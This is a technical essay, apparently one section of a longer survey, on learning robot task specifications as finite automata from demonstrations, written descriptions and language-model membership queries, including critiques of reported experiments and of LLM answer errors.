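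With several automata, "smallest" no longer has a single meaning. The same examples also fit a pair made up of a one-state automaton, which accepts everything, and a three-state automaton. Sizes (2, 2) and (1, 3) are incomparable, since each is smaller in one position. One solution beats another if it is at least as small in every position and smaller in at least one. The algorithm returns the Pareto front, which is the set of solutions that no other solution beats. It starts from the smallest sizes, adds one state at a time, and skips any combination of sizes that an existing solution beats. Among solutions of the same size, it keeps those with the fewest edges between different states.

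Searching the whole front takes longer than finding one DFA, though the running times on individual problems were similar. With ten labelled examples and a ten-minute limit, the program handled up to 11 automata over two symbols, or eight over four symbols. With two automata over four symbols, it handled up to 190 examples. DISS needed far fewer examples on the grid, so the extra time hardly mattered there.

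### How the split changes the answer

DISS treats the identification program as a black box, so Lauffer and colleagues could replace it with their own without changing the rest of the search. They adapted the size formula to several automata and let the number of automata vary at random during the search. The new version needed about as much time and as many conjectured labels as the old one, but didn't make the same error.

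The recordings were the same, so the improvement came from the notation. In the size formula, each edge in an automaton with m states over four symbols adds ln 4 + 2 ln m to the size, to specify the symbol and both states. That is about 4.2 in the robot's four-state table, so leaving out the edge from "recharged" to "failed" on lava reduces the size by 4.2. If the recordings are equally surprising under both automata, a weight of θ = 1 makes the automaton that allows lava after recharging 64 times as probable as the correct one.

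Separate rules remove most of this advantage. "Avoid lava" needs one edge in total, because it doesn't track whether the robot has recharged. The three automata in the table have a combined size of 34.3. A two-automaton version that allows lava after recharging has a combined size of 33.4, so it is still favoured, but only by a factor of 2.6. Size alone therefore doesn't explain why the search found the right rule. Small differences in surprise or the random choices in the search may have decided the outcome.

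The notation also affects what happens when a recharged robot drives into water. Taken literally, the three rules give the strict reading, in which getting wet is allowed but recharging again before drying off is a failure. The formula gives these sizes for the strict reading and for the one in which water no longer matters after recharging:

| After recharging | As one automaton | Split into several |
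|---|---|---|
| Water no longer matters | 40.4 | 34.1 |
| Recharging again while wet is a failure | 64.5 | 34.3 |

If each reading is written as a single automaton and the demonstrations are equally surprising under both, the lenient reading is about 28 billion times as probable as the strict one. With the split versions, the odds are close to even. The demonstrations are the same in both cases, so a high probability for either reading mostly reflects how the designer chose to write tasks down.

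The split depends on details of the search. The "dry off first" automaton already has a failed state, and lava could lead there too. The "avoid lava" automaton would then be redundant and could shrink to one state. That would give sizes of (1, 2, 3), which are better than (2, 2, 3), so the three separate rules would no longer be on the Pareto front. They stay on it if every automaton must have at least two states, and the pseudocode in the extended version by Lauffer and colleagues starts the search at that size.

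*Efficient Decomposition Identification of Deterministic Finite Automata from Examples* (Meng, An and colleagues, 2025) speeds up the search by shrinking the prefix tree before it reaches the solver. The method merges prefixes that have the same label and the same continuations. For one set of examples of length ten over five symbols, this reduced the tree from 3.4 million nodes to about 444,000. Negative examples are kept separate because, if they shared a node, the solver could satisfy that node's condition by rejecting only one of them. The new encoding solved all 1,090 problems with four automata over four symbols, while the older one solved 85 and mostly ran out of memory on the rest.

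Meng and colleagues also propose a criterion that doesn't fix the number of automata in advance. It minimises the total number of states and breaks ties in favour of more automata of similar size. Given enough examples, it would produce two automata for the strict reading of the robot's task, one that requires recharging and one that combines the rules about lava and drying off.

Splitting a task into several automata can also lose the order of its steps. Suppose a robot must visit a drying station and then recharge. The labelled examples are one success, (drying, recharge), and three failures, which are (drying), (recharge) and the empty sequence. If the learner is restricted to two automata with two states each and uses as few edges as possible, the only answer that fits is to visit a drying station and recharge in either order. That answer wrongly accepts (recharge, drying). The smallest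 single automaton has three states and, with the fewest edges, gets the order right. Both answers are on the Pareto front, but a learner whose sizes are fixed beforehand finds only the wrong one and has no other answer to compare it with.

### Sub-goals and the order experts prefer

Experts often have habits as well as a task, and a probabilistic DFA can record both by giving each transition a probability. The probability of a sequence is the product of its transition probabilities and the probability of stopping at the end. The automaton accepts every sequence whose probability is above zero.

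Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata*, build such an automaton from sub-goals. They cluster the states in the demonstrations and treat those common to many demonstrations as sub-goals. Each state of the automaton stands for the set of sub-goals completed so far. Each transition adds a sub-goal to that set, and its probability is the share of demonstrations reaching the set that completed that sub-goal next. The researchers say the method is computationally efficient and suits long tasks, which earlier methods struggle with. They also expect domain experts to find the automaton easy to understand and adjust.

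If each state is the set of sub-goals completed so far, the automaton stays small because it doesn't need a separate branch for every history. With three sub-goals, it has eight states and 12 transitions. Each of the six orders still has one transition that no other order uses, so the automaton accepts all six only if each is demonstrated. With four sub-goals, every transition belongs to at least two orders. Twelve well-chosen demonstrations can cover all the transitions, and the automaton then accepts all 24 orders.

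An order that the demonstrations don't cover gets probability zero, and the automaton rejects it, so a preference can turn into a requirement. Suppose a robot has to fetch two parcels in either order, and experts fetch the nearer one first 90% of the time. Nine independent demonstrations all show the same order with probability 0.9⁹, or about 39%, and the automaton then rejects the other order as if the task forbade it. It takes 29 demonstrations to have a 95% chance of seeing the less common order at least once. Giving unseen orders a small probability would avoid this error, but the automaton would then also accept orders that really are forbidden.

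A model of the expert's alternatives can sometimes settle the matter, which counts alone can't do. If experts always fetch the farther parcel first even though the other order would be easier, they probably have a reason. DISS can use this kind of evidence because it plans for each candidate task in the expert's environment.

Treating common states as sub-goals has a similar weakness. If a building has a single door between the start and the parcels, every demonstration passes through it, and clustering may identify the doorway as a sub-goal. A robot following the resulting automaton would then detour through that door even in a building with a second, closer one. More demonstrations in the original building would only make the mistake look better supported.

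### Merging histories under safety rules

In *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2025) learn a probabilistic DFA without first looking for sub-goals. They arrange the demonstrations in a prefix tree, count how many pass through each node, and repeatedly merge nodes whose futures look similar enough. The counts give the probabilities. A parameter α controls how readily nodes merge, and how to choose it is still an open problem.

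Watanabe and colleagues tested this on the five recordings from which the 2017 method had learned the rule about drying off. Their program took less than 0.01 seconds, compared with 95 seconds for the search through 930 rules. With α = 0.4, it learned that the robot must reach a charger and must visit a drying tile after getting wet. It also learned that the robot must reach the charger exactly one step after leaving the drying tile, because the robot did so in every recording that included a drying tile. The temporal logic in the 2017 experiment had no "next" operator, so that method couldn't have made this mistake. With α = 4, the program merged so much that the automaton only required the robot to reach a charger and had no safety requirements.

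To prevent this, a designer supplies a safety formula. Watanabe and colleagues translate it into a second automaton and label each node of the prefix tree with the state that automaton would be in. The program may merge two nodes only if their labels match. If no demonstration violates the formula, no sequence that the final automaton accepts can violate it, whatever the value of α.

One could also learn the automaton first and remove unsafe sequences afterwards. This is just as safe, but deleting transitions changes the remaining probabilities, so they reflect the experts' preferences less accurately. The average error in the probabilities was 1.65 × 10⁻³ with this method and 7.42 × 10⁻⁵ when the program restricted the merges instead. On the five recordings, removing unsafe sequences afterwards also left an automaton with 13 states, while restricting the merges kept the automaton small.

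However, the safety formula already contains a large part of the task. It forbids lava, and it forbids charging after water until the robot has visited a drying tile or spent ten steps on empty tiles. The rule that the 2017 method had to find is therefore an input here, and the five recordings mainly have to show that the robot should reach a charger. Similarly, in the cocktail experiment, a robot pours three liquors, and the formula forbids pouring the third before the other two. The three demonstrations add that the robot has to pour all three, and which of the first two it should preferably pour first.

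Watanabe and colleagues also define a demonstration as a sequence that fulfils the task. The unfinished recording from the 8×8 grid, in which the robot slips into water and stops after drying off, would violate this assumption, and their program would accept (water, drying) as a success.

### Planning against the environment

Once they have the automaton, Watanabe and colleagues model the world as a game in which the robot and its environment take turns. The designer supplies this model too, including each side's available moves and the cost of each action. In one example, a car has to reach a charging station while a pedestrian walks in the top two rows of the grid. The planner treats the pedestrian as an opponent who might make the worst possible move for the car at every turn.

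The planner pairs each game position with an automaton state and works backwards from successful endings. At each pair it stores the best trade-offs between energy and preference score, which is the negative logarithm of a sequence's probability (lower is better). On the robot's turn, it combines the trade-offs from all available actions and discards any that are worse than another on both measures. On the environment's turn, it keeps only the bounds on energy and preference score that hold for every move the environment could make.

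For the car and pedestrian, this produced eight trade-offs. One limits the energy cost to 12 and the preference cost to 15.39, while another raises the energy limit to 47 and lowers the preference limit to 5.24. In a similar game, in which a vehicle has to catch a moving school of fish and find a shipwreck, the vehicle completed the task in all 1,000 simulated runs and stayed within the computed bounds. Computing the trade-offs took up to 27 minutes in the largest of four benchmarks.

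If a winning strategy exists, the robot is certain to finish the learned task within the chosen bounds, without breaking the safety formula, against any sequence of moves the model allows. The guarantee doesn't apply if the pedestrian steps into the third row. It also doesn't ensure that the learned automaton matches what the experts were trying to do.

That last gap can lead the planner to guarantee the wrong behavior. Suppose the task is again to visit a drying station and then recharge, and the safety formula only forbids lava. All the demonstrations are (drying, recharge). The states before and after drying have the same safety label, so a loose enough α allows the program to merge them. In the merged state, half the counts belong to "drying", which leads back to the same state, and half belong to "recharge", which completes the task. The automaton therefore gives the demonstrated sequence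 a probability of 1/4 and the single event (recharge) a probability of 1/2. The planner would then rank this shortcut, which no expert took, above the demonstrated sequence, and could guarantee that the robot takes it.

### Advice about the target language

The structural assumptions so far apply to learning from fixed data. Fica and Otop (2025), in *Active Automata Learning with Advice*, add assumptions to L∗, which learns by asking a teacher questions. The advice is a set of rewrite rules for replacing one string of events with another without ever changing whether a sequence fulfils the task. DISS merges repeated tiles before learning, which amounts to a rule that (water, water) can always become (water).

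The algorithm uses the advice to answer some of L∗'s queries itself. For a membership query, it rewrites the sequence until no rule applies and checks whether it already has an answer for the result. Before an equivalence query, it checks whether the two sides of each rule lead to the same state from every state of the proposed automaton. If they don't, it constructs two sequences that the advice treats as equivalent but the automaton labels differently. One of them must be a counterexample, and a single membership query determines which.

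How much this saves depends on the advice. Fica and Otop tested it on random automata with 500 to 1,000 states, in which repeating one particular symbol made no difference. Telling the algorithm this reduced membership queries by only 5% on average and equivalence queries by 15%, and membership queries rose in 16 of 100 cases. The savings were much larger for systems made of two random automata with separate alphabets, where the order of events from different components doesn't matter. Telling the algorithm that reduced membership queries by 64% on average and equivalence queries by 98%.

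Fica and Otop warn that wrong advice can prevent the algorithm from learning the target. In the robot's task, a plausible mistake would be to say that the order of consecutive visits to drying and recharge never matters. This is true for a dry robot, but the rule applies anywhere in a sequence, so it also treats (water, drying, recharge), which succeeds, as equivalent to (water, recharge, drying), which fails. The algorithm then gives both sequences the label of whichever one it asks about first. Even if a teacher could answer equivalence queries and returned the other sequence as a counterexample, the algorithm would keep inferring the wrong label for it.

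Fica and Otop describe an extension that can express the correct rule by restricting each rewrite to places where the events before and after it match given patterns. The robot's designer could allow the swap only when no water comes earlier in the sequence. Another variant uses one-way advice, such as a rule that a failed sequence stays a failure whatever events come before or after it. After a single query about (lava), the algorithm can reject every sequence that contains lava. Reasoning with one-way rules generally takes more computation, because the algorithm can no longer reduce two sequences to a common form and look up one answer for both.

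## Adding a written description through yes, no and unsure questions

Giving L∗ advice requires rewrite rules that hold everywhere in a sequence. Few people could write these correctly, even for a task they know well, but most could describe the task in a few sentences. L∗LM, which Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues presented in May 2025, learns an automaton from such a description together with demonstrations. A language model uses the description to answer membership queries about single sequences, and an ordinary automaton learner handles the rest of the learning.

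In exploratory experiments, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues had also asked language models to write the whole automaton, and got "seemingly random structure" that had little to do with the task. Current models would probably do better, but an automaton they wrote might still not agree with the known examples, whereas L∗LM guarantees this agreement whatever the model answers.

### What the model sees and what it may answer

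The prompt starts with the user's description, followed by instructions for answering, a request to show the reasoning, and a list of sequences with known labels. The learner then asks the model whether a given sequence is a positive example. Earlier questions and answers stay in the prompt.

A program could easily misread an answer in free prose, so L∗LM constrains the output with a grammar. The model may write any amount of reasoning, followed by a fixed marker for the final answer and then "yes", "no" or "unsure". The software enforces this pattern by blocking any continuation that would break it. The reasoning and the final word can come from different models, so a commercial model that doesn't support such constraints can still write the reasoning.

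Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues added the answer "unsure" because models often wrote in their reasoning that they were unsure and then gave a definite answer anyway. The resulting automata had features that neither the description nor the examples justified. "Unsure" is sometimes the right answer, since the user may have left out a rule, and in the experiments the model received no information about the wind or the layout of the grid.

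A cache between the learner and the model stores the known labels and every answer so far. If the answer to a question is already stored, the cache returns it without querying the model, so the model cannot contradict a known example.

### Choosing the questions

L∗LM can use L∗ as its learner, but its main learner is a short candidate-elimination loop built on a SAT-based identification program. The user sets a limit on the number of questions, and the loop repeats steps 1 to 4 until it reaches that limit.

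1. Find the two smallest automata that are consistent with all the labels so far.
2. Draw a sequence that one of them accepts and the other rejects.
3. Ask the model whether this sequence is a positive example.
4. Add the sequence to the positive examples if the answer is "yes" and to the negative examples if it is "no". If the answer is "unsure", add nothing.
5. When the budget runs out, return the smallest consistent automaton.

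Suppose the learner already knows that (recharge) is positive and (water) is negative. It measures an automaton's size by the number of states, then by the number of edges between different states. A one-state automaton accepts everything or nothing, so none fits. Exactly two automata with two states and one such edge fit. One accepts a sequence if the robot recharges at some point, and the other accepts it if the robot never touches water.

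In the first round, the loop might draw (water, recharge), which "recharge at some point" accepts and "never touch water" rejects. Under the description, the robot must dry off before recharging, so the model answers "no". That eliminates "recharge at some point" and leaves "never touch water" as the smallest automaton. Five automata with two states and two edges are now tied as the next smallest. Suppose the solver returns the one in which drying undoes the effect of water, so that it accepts every sequence that leaves the robot dry.

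In the second round, the loop might draw (water, drying, recharge), which "never touch water" rejects and "end up dry" accepts. The model answers "yes", and "end up dry" becomes the smallest automaton consistent with all four examples. But it also accepts (lava) and the empty sequence, so the learner needs more questions to learn that the robot must recharge and avoid lava.

The result of a round depends heavily on which sequence the loop draws. In the first round it could also have drawn (recharge, water), for which "yes" would have eliminated "never touch water" and "no" would have eliminated "recharge at some point". The description doesn't make clear which answer is right for that sequence.

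If the description left out the rule about drying off, a careful model would answer "unsure" to (water, recharge). The labels would stay the same, and the loop could draw another sequence for the same pair of automata, such as (lava). The model would answer "no" to that, which eliminates "never touch water". An "unsure" answer therefore uses up one question but does no other harm.

The exception is when the two smallest automata differ only on sequences that the model is unsure about, because no answer can separate them. The solver may then keep returning the same pair until the budget runs out, even if a third automaton differs from both on a sequence the model could easily label.

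### Joining the answers to the demonstrations

L∗LM combines the description and the demonstrations by turning both into labelled examples. DISS already turns demonstrations into conjectured labels and passes them to an identification program. L∗LM replaces that program with its question-asking learner, and neither DISS nor the learner depends on how the other works.

In the running example of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, the user asks the robot to recharge and avoid lava but forgets to mention drying off. The search could go as follows.

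1. The learner starts without any conjectured labels. It questions the model and arrives at "recharge and avoid lava".
2. From the expert's detour to the drying tile, DISS conjectures that (water, recharge) is negative.
3. The conjectured label goes into the learner's examples and into the model's prompt.
4. The learner asks a new set of questions and returns an automaton consistent with both the model's answers and the conjectured label.

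The demonstrations supply the rule missing from the description, and the model's answers rule out many automata that DISS would otherwise have to plan for. The demonstrations can also provide evidence for a rule that is in the description. For example, if a candidate automaton only requires the robot to recharge, DISS may conjecture that (lava, recharge) is negative, because the expert passed up a shortcut through the lava.

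DISS always reverses the candidate's label, so each conjecture has the form of a counterexample in L∗. But the new label is a guess, whereas the teacher in L∗ supplies the correct one. The cache doesn't distinguish guessed labels from correct ones, so if L∗ queries (water, recharge) after DISS has labelled it negative, the cache returns "no" without querying the model.

After a fixed number of rounds, L∗LM returns the candidate with the lowest energy. The energy has no term for agreement with the description. The model's answers therefore influence which automata the search proposes, but have no direct influence on which of them it finally picks. In the published pseudocode, each round also starts from the labels that DISS supplies. An answer from an earlier round has an effect only if the learner asks the same question again and gets it from the cache. In principle, a candidate from a round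 without any questions about lava could win even though it permits lava. (The pseudocode compares candidates by surprise alone, while the text uses energy.)

### The robot experiment

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested L∗LM on the robot's task with two demonstrations, one that went to a charger and one that included the detour to dry off. The language model was Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open-weight model that is now about three years old. They varied four settings:

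- The prompt either stated all three rules or had "unknown" in place of the rule about drying off.
- The grammar either allowed "unsure" or required "yes" or "no".
- The learner was either the candidate-elimination loop or L∗. L∗ can't leave a cell of its table empty, so the researchers converted each "unsure" to "no".
- The learner could ask between 0 and 32 questions in each round of DISS.

With a budget of zero, L∗LM is the same as DISS, and those runs never reached an energy as low as the true automaton's. Larger budgets tended to give lower final energies with either learner. The description therefore helped the search, even though the energy doesn't measure how well an automaton agrees with the description.

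But the description wasn't enough by itself. In the first round the learner has no labels from the demonstrations, so its automaton reflects only the model's answers. Even with all three rules in the prompt, the search took 5 to 15 rounds to find a good automaton. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues found this somewhat surprising and concluded that analysing the demonstrations is still necessary.

The experiment only partly supports that conclusion, because every round also adds a new set of questions. With a budget of 32 questions per round, ten rounds allow up to 320 questions and produce ten candidates to choose from. Some of the improvement might have appeared even without DISS's conjectured labels. Running the same number of rounds without those labels would test this, but the experiment did not include that setting.

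Stating the rule about drying off made little difference to candidate elimination but helped L∗ substantially. In the earlier version of the paper, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues suggest that candidate elimination could make up for the missing rule with labels from DISS. Common sense may also have helped. The prompt identifies the lava, water, recharging and drying tiles even when the third rule is missing, and a model might infer that a wet robot should dry off before it touches a charger. The authors call such knowledge a possible "double-edged sword" for tasks whose rules are counter-intuitive. Repeating the test with meaningless tile names would show how much of the missing rule came from the demonstrations.

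Allowing "unsure" improved the results, most clearly for L∗, which received "no" each time the model was unsure. One likely reason is that "no" is usually right for this task. Of the 64 possible sequences of three events, at most 14 succeed under any of the four readings of water after recharging. Replacing a guess with "no" may therefore have removed more errors than it introduced. For a task that most sequences fulfil, changing "unsure" to "no" would usually give the wrong label.

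Candidate elimination did at least as well as L∗ throughout, and L∗ often levelled off just above the energy of the true automaton. The gap was largest when the third rule was missing or "unsure" wasn't allowed. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues say this is because L∗ queries whatever sequences it needs to fill in its transitions, many of which hardly affect the choice between small automata. A wrong answer about any of them can still add an unnecessary state, and DISS then needs a label to correct it. Candidate elimination uses only questions that distinguish two small candidates, so each answer is more informative.

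(The text and the captions of the conference paper disagree about which plots show which learner. The text seems to have kept the order from the earlier version, so the captions are probably right. The findings above refer to the learners by name, so the mix-up doesn't affect them.)

All these results use energy as the measure of success. The plots show the lowest energy found so far in each round, with a line marking the energy of the true automaton. An automaton on or below this line explains the two demonstrations at least as well as the true one by this measure, but it can still label other sequences wrongly. Many runs found exactly the right automaton, while others found variants that were "nearly indistinguishable given the demonstration and the particular environment." The paper doesn't report how many runs had each outcome, or how many sequences the variants label correctly. The second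 figure would matter more to someone who wanted to use the automaton on a different grid.

### One rule checked out of three

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues published part of an exchange between the learner and the model. The prompt contained all three rules, nine labelled examples and an instruction to reason step by step. It offered only "yes" and "no" as final answers, although the appendix's heading also mentions "unsure". The table lists the seven questions in order, each with the one rule that the model mentioned in its answer.

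| Sequence | Rule mentioned | Answer | What the three rules imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| (lava, lava, water) | must recharge | no | no |
| (recharge, water) | must recharge | yes | depends on the third rule |
| (lava, water) | no lava | no | no |
| (recharge, recharge, drying) | must recharge | yes | yes |
| (recharge, water, water) | no lava | yes | depends on the third rule |
| (recharge, recharge) | must recharge | yes | yes |
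| (recharge, lava, drying, recharge) | no lava | no | no |

Each time, the model wrote that it would check all the rules, but it checked only one before giving its final answer. One check can justify a "no", since a single broken rule makes the sequence a failure, but it can't justify any of the four "yes" answers, which require all three rules to hold. Those answers are correct or at least defensible only because none of the four sequences contains lava or has the robot recharge after getting wet. If the model checked only whether the robot recharged, it would also answer "yes" for (lava, recharge).

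The grammar can't prevent this, because it lets the model give its final answer after any amount of reasoning. A stricter grammar could require a separate verdict on each rule first, so that the model couldn't skip a rule, though it could still get a verdict wrong. Newer models would probably check all three rules without this requirement.

Three of the seven questions were also unnecessary, because repeated tiles count as one under the rules in the prompt. This makes (lava, lava, water) the same as (lava, water), and (recharge, water, water) the same as (recharge, water). It also reduces (recharge, recharge) to (recharge), which was already among the positive examples. If repeats had been merged before asking, these three answers could have been taken from the cache.

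### What the third rule leaves open

Better reasoning wouldn't settle how to classify (recharge, water), because the prompt is unclear. Under its third rule, if the robot visits water, it must visit drying before recharge, "i.e., the robot must dry off before recharging." Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues don't discuss how this applies to a robot that gets wet only after recharging. If the rule applies to the whole sequence, (recharge, water) is a failure, because the robot didn't visit drying before it recharged. If the rule applies only when a wet robot recharges, the sequence is a success. The rule could also mean that a robot that gets wet after recharging must dry off and recharge again, which would leave the task unfinished.

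The whole-sequence interpretation is the most literal, but it accepts (drying, water, recharge) because the robot visits drying before recharge, even though it is wet when it reaches the charger. The second half of the rule clearly forbids this, so a reader has to go beyond the literal wording to make sense of the rule. In the earlier version of the paper, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues described the rule as requiring a visit to drying between water "and then" recharge. That wording suggests that the rule applies only when a wet robot recharges, which fits the model's "yes".

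Demonstrations may not settle the question either, since the original DISS experiment by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues did not determine what follows a visit to one kind of tile, most likely the charger. Some of the nearly indistinguishable variants that L∗LM found may differ from the true automaton on this point.

If neither the demonstrations nor the wording settles whether (recharge, water) is a success, a single "yes" from the model can. The automaton then treats it as a success, and nothing in the automaton shows that the model had only checked whether the robot recharged. If the model could have answered "unsure", the learner would at least have had a record that this case was undecided.

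### Keeping "unsure" as a gap

Converting "unsure" to "no" turns a gap in the teacher's knowledge into a claim about the task. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues write that they know of no extension of L∗ that supports "unsure", although they cite a paper that provides one. That paper, *Automata Learning with an Incomplete Teacher* (Moeller, Wiener and colleagues, 2023), adapts L∗ to teachers with gaps in their knowledge, using a solver to help fill them in.

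An observation table for the robot's task shows the difference this makes. Suppose the teacher is unsure about everything that follows (recharge, water). The table's first four rows stand for the states dry, recharged, wet and failed.

| Events so far | then nothing | then recharge | then drying, recharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | no | yes | yes |
| recharge | yes | yes | yes |
| water | no | no | yes |
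| lava | no | no | no |
| recharge, water | ? | ? | ? |

In the L∗LM experiment, L∗ would write "no" in all three open cells. The bottom row would then match the row for lava, so the automaton would treat driving into water after recharging as a permanent failure, even though the teacher never said it was.

A learner that keeps the gaps can fill in the row to match any of the four above it. Matching "recharge" means water no longer matters after recharging. Matching "water" means the robot has to dry off and recharge again, and matching "lava" means it has failed permanently. Matching the top row would mean that water somehow returns the robot to its dry starting state.

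Under the strict reading, the robot may get wet but may not recharge again until it has dried off. This reading needs the row "yes, no, yes", which matches none of the four rows above, so it requires a fifth state. A learner that prefers the smallest automaton won't propose a fifth state unless further answers rule out all four smaller options. Even if the answer for (recharge, water) is "yes", such a learner chooses the lenient reading, because "recharge" is the only row above that starts with "yes".

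In *Automata Learning with an Incomplete Teacher*, a set of slides named after the 2023 paper, Laumen (2025) explains how Moeller and colleagues' method fills in the gaps. Each cell becomes a true-or-false variable, and known answers fix some of these variables. The solver looks for values of the rest that make every lower row match some upper row while keeping all the upper rows different. If it succeeds, the learner reads an automaton off the table and proposes it. The teacher checks only that the automaton agrees with every sequence whose label the teacher knows. If the automaton gets one wrong, the teacher returns that sequence as a counterexample, and its endings become new columns.

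Sometimes no values work, which means the table has too few states. In ordinary L∗, a lower row that matches no upper row shows which state is missing. With gaps in the table, the learner can't determine which lower row to promote, so it makes a separate table for each possibility and works through them in order of size. This guarantees the smallest automaton that agrees with the teacher's answers, but the number of tables grows quickly. In tests that Laumen reports, learning an automaton with five states took an average of 0.12 seconds and about nine tables, while one with eleven states took an average of 25 minutes and 933 tables. The robot's task is small enough that this growth doesn't matter.

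Stan, Pommellet and Jacquot (2026), in *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher*, avoid the extra tables. In a single step, their solver fills in the gaps and decides which rows count as states. When this is impossible, it returns a small set of conditions that can't all hold, which indicate which rows to promote. On a benchmark of random automata with a ten-minute limit, their program solved 98% of the problems in 6 seconds on average, compared with 96% in 24 seconds for the 2023 program. In exchange, their program doesn't always return the smallest automaton.

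Their teacher can also supply partial knowledge of the form "if this sequence is accepted, so is that one". For example, if (recharge, water, recharge) is accepted, so is (recharge, water). This implication holds under all four readings of the robot's task, so a teacher can be certain of it without knowing the label of either sequence. In the table, it rules out matching the bottom row to the top one, the option that made no sense. L∗LM's grammar cannot express such an answer, although a language model could probably give it.

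A newer algorithm, presented by Laumen, Snel and Vaandrager (2026) in *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata*, stores the answers in a tree instead of a table. It counts two histories as different only if some continuation gives them opposite known labels, so a gap never separates them. The number of histories that all differ from one another is a lower bound on the number of states. The learner uses a solver to look for an automaton of that size and adds a state whenever none exists. Within 200 seconds, it solved 1,805 of 1,900 benchmark problems, while the 2023 method solved 1,073. (The 2023 method did much better in the test by Stan and colleagues, but that test used a longer time limit, so the percentages aren't comparable.) Gaps can still make learning much harder in the worst case. Laumen and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of questions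 that is exponential in the number of states, while the bound for ordinary L∗ is polynomial.

They also give an example in which keeping the gaps makes the automaton smaller. The teacher accepts sequences with an even number of a's and an even number of b's, rejects all sequences of odd length, and doesn't care about the rest. Two states are enough, because the automaton can accept every sequence of even length. If the learner converted each "don't care" to "no", it would have to track the a's and b's separately, which takes four states. In a more practical example, an online store crashes when a customer removes an item after adding it to the cart twice. An automaton that accepts exactly the inputs that cause the crash needs 20 states, partly because it has to keep track of logins and logouts. When the teacher can leave gaps, the learner finds a much smaller automaton that describes just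 the bug.

Choosing whatever makes the automaton small is reasonable in these examples because the teacher doesn't care how the gaps are filled. Someone who asks a robot to recharge may care a lot whether it then drives into water, even if the description doesn't mention it. In that case there is a right answer, and "unsure" means that the model didn't provide it. Better learners don't automatically treat "unsure" as "no", but they still fill the gap with whichever answer keeps the automaton small or whichever the solver returns. To find the right answer, the learner would have to ask the user about the sequences the model labelled "unsure".

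## Wrong answers from the language model and how to learn despite them

An "unsure" answer shows where the description has a gap, but a wrong "yes" or "no" looks like any other answer, and L∗LM caches it as true. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tried to measure how often language models make such mistakes before moving on to the robot.

### Seven small languages

The experiments used the seven Tomita grammars, simple languages over the symbols 0 and 1 that researchers often use to test automaton learners. For each grammar, the learner put 30 membership queries to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. The prompt described the rule in words, gave eight labelled examples, and told the model to reply only "true" or "false".

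| Rule in the prompt | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Only 1s | 23 | 7 |
| 2. Repetitions of (1, 0) | 29 | 1 |
| 3. No odd run of 1s later followed by an odd run of 0s | 0 | 30 |
| 4. No three 0s in a row | 12 | 18 |
| 5. An even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 20 | 10 |
| 6. Number of 0s minus number of 1s is a multiple of 4 | 20 | 10 |
| 7. (0, 1) appears at most once | 0 | 30 |

The error rates run from 3.33% to 100%, with a median of 33.33%. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues concluded that L∗LM can't rely on a language model alone, so they added demonstrations.

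The conclusion may be right, but these figures are very unlikely to be the error rates of two working language models. Random guessing would get all 30 answers wrong about once in a billion tries, yet this happened on two of the seven grammars. To be wrong every time, a model would in effect have to find the right answer and reverse it, so a learner could have got every answer right by swapping "true" and "false". A fault in the test program seems more likely. It might have reversed the labels, or counted answers it couldn't read as wrong.

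Other details suggest the same thing. The two models got identical counts on all seven grammars, although GPT-4 Turbo is much stronger, and rewording the prompts made no difference. When the models could also answer "unsure", the numbers of right and wrong answers did not change, and one to three "unsure" answers were added to the original 30. According to the paper, the "unsure" option reduced error rates by up to 10%. That fits the largest drop in the tables, from 30 wrong out of 30 to 30 wrong out of 33, which comes entirely from the larger total.

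Two of the prompts also contradict themselves. The prompt for grammar 5 lists (1, 0, 0, 1) as a bad sequence, although it has two 0s and two 1s. The prompt for grammar 6 says the difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s must be a multiple of 4, but it lists (0, 1, 1, 1, 1) as good, although the difference is 3. The 4 is probably a slip, because all eight of the prompt's examples fit "a multiple of 3", the usual definition of this grammar. But the slip can't explain ten wrong answers by itself, because the two rules disagree on only four of the 31 sequences with up to four symbols.

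So the test gives no usable error rate. It also made the models answer without reasoning first, which alone more than doubled the errors in a later measurement with more than a thousand questions per prompt.

### Why asking again doesn't help

Asking the language model the same question many times and taking the majority answer helps if the model is right more often than not on that question. If it answers correctly with probability 0.6, the majority of 101 samples is right about 98% of the time. But if the probability is 0.4, more samples raise the chance of a wrong answer, from 60% with one sample to about 98% with 101.

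Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez (2026), in *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query*, call an error persistent when the model's most likely answer to a question is wrong. They looked for such errors by asking GPT-4o-mini whether binary numbers were divisible by 3, with 30 samples for each number. For several numbers, fewer than half the answers were right. Where the share of right answers was close to half, 30 samples are too few to show that the most likely answer is wrong, but a majority vote would clearly be wrong for some of the other numbers.

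Chance errors can also become permanent. A learner that caches the model's first answer, as L∗LM does, reuses that answer even if the model would usually have answered differently.

### A fallible teacher with a perfect examiner

A single wrong answer can cause a serious error in the automaton that L∗ learns. In the robot's task, L∗ distinguishes the "wet" state from the "failed" state because (drying, recharge) completes the task after water but not after lava. If the model wrongly answers "yes" to (lava, drying, recharge), the observation table's rows for these two states may be identical. L∗ then merges the states, and its automaton allows a robot to drive through lava as long as it dries off afterwards. Other wrong answers add unnecessary states.

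Angluin called a teacher "minimally adequate" if it answers both membership and equivalence queries correctly. In *LLMs as Probabilistic Minimally Adequate Teachers for DFA Learning*, Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez (2024) described a probabilistic version that may answer membership queries wrongly but always answers equivalence queries correctly.

Dana Angluin and three co-authors studied a similar problem in 1997. Their algorithm, LearnAnyway, runs an ordinary learner and replaces a stored answer whenever a counterexample proves it wrong. It eventually learns the correct automaton, but long counterexamples slow it down. The learner has to ask new questions to analyse each counterexample, and longer ones require more questions, each of which can introduce another error. In a test on one small automaton in the 2024 paper, the number of errors kept growing with the length of the counterexamples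 even after the number of questions had levelled off.

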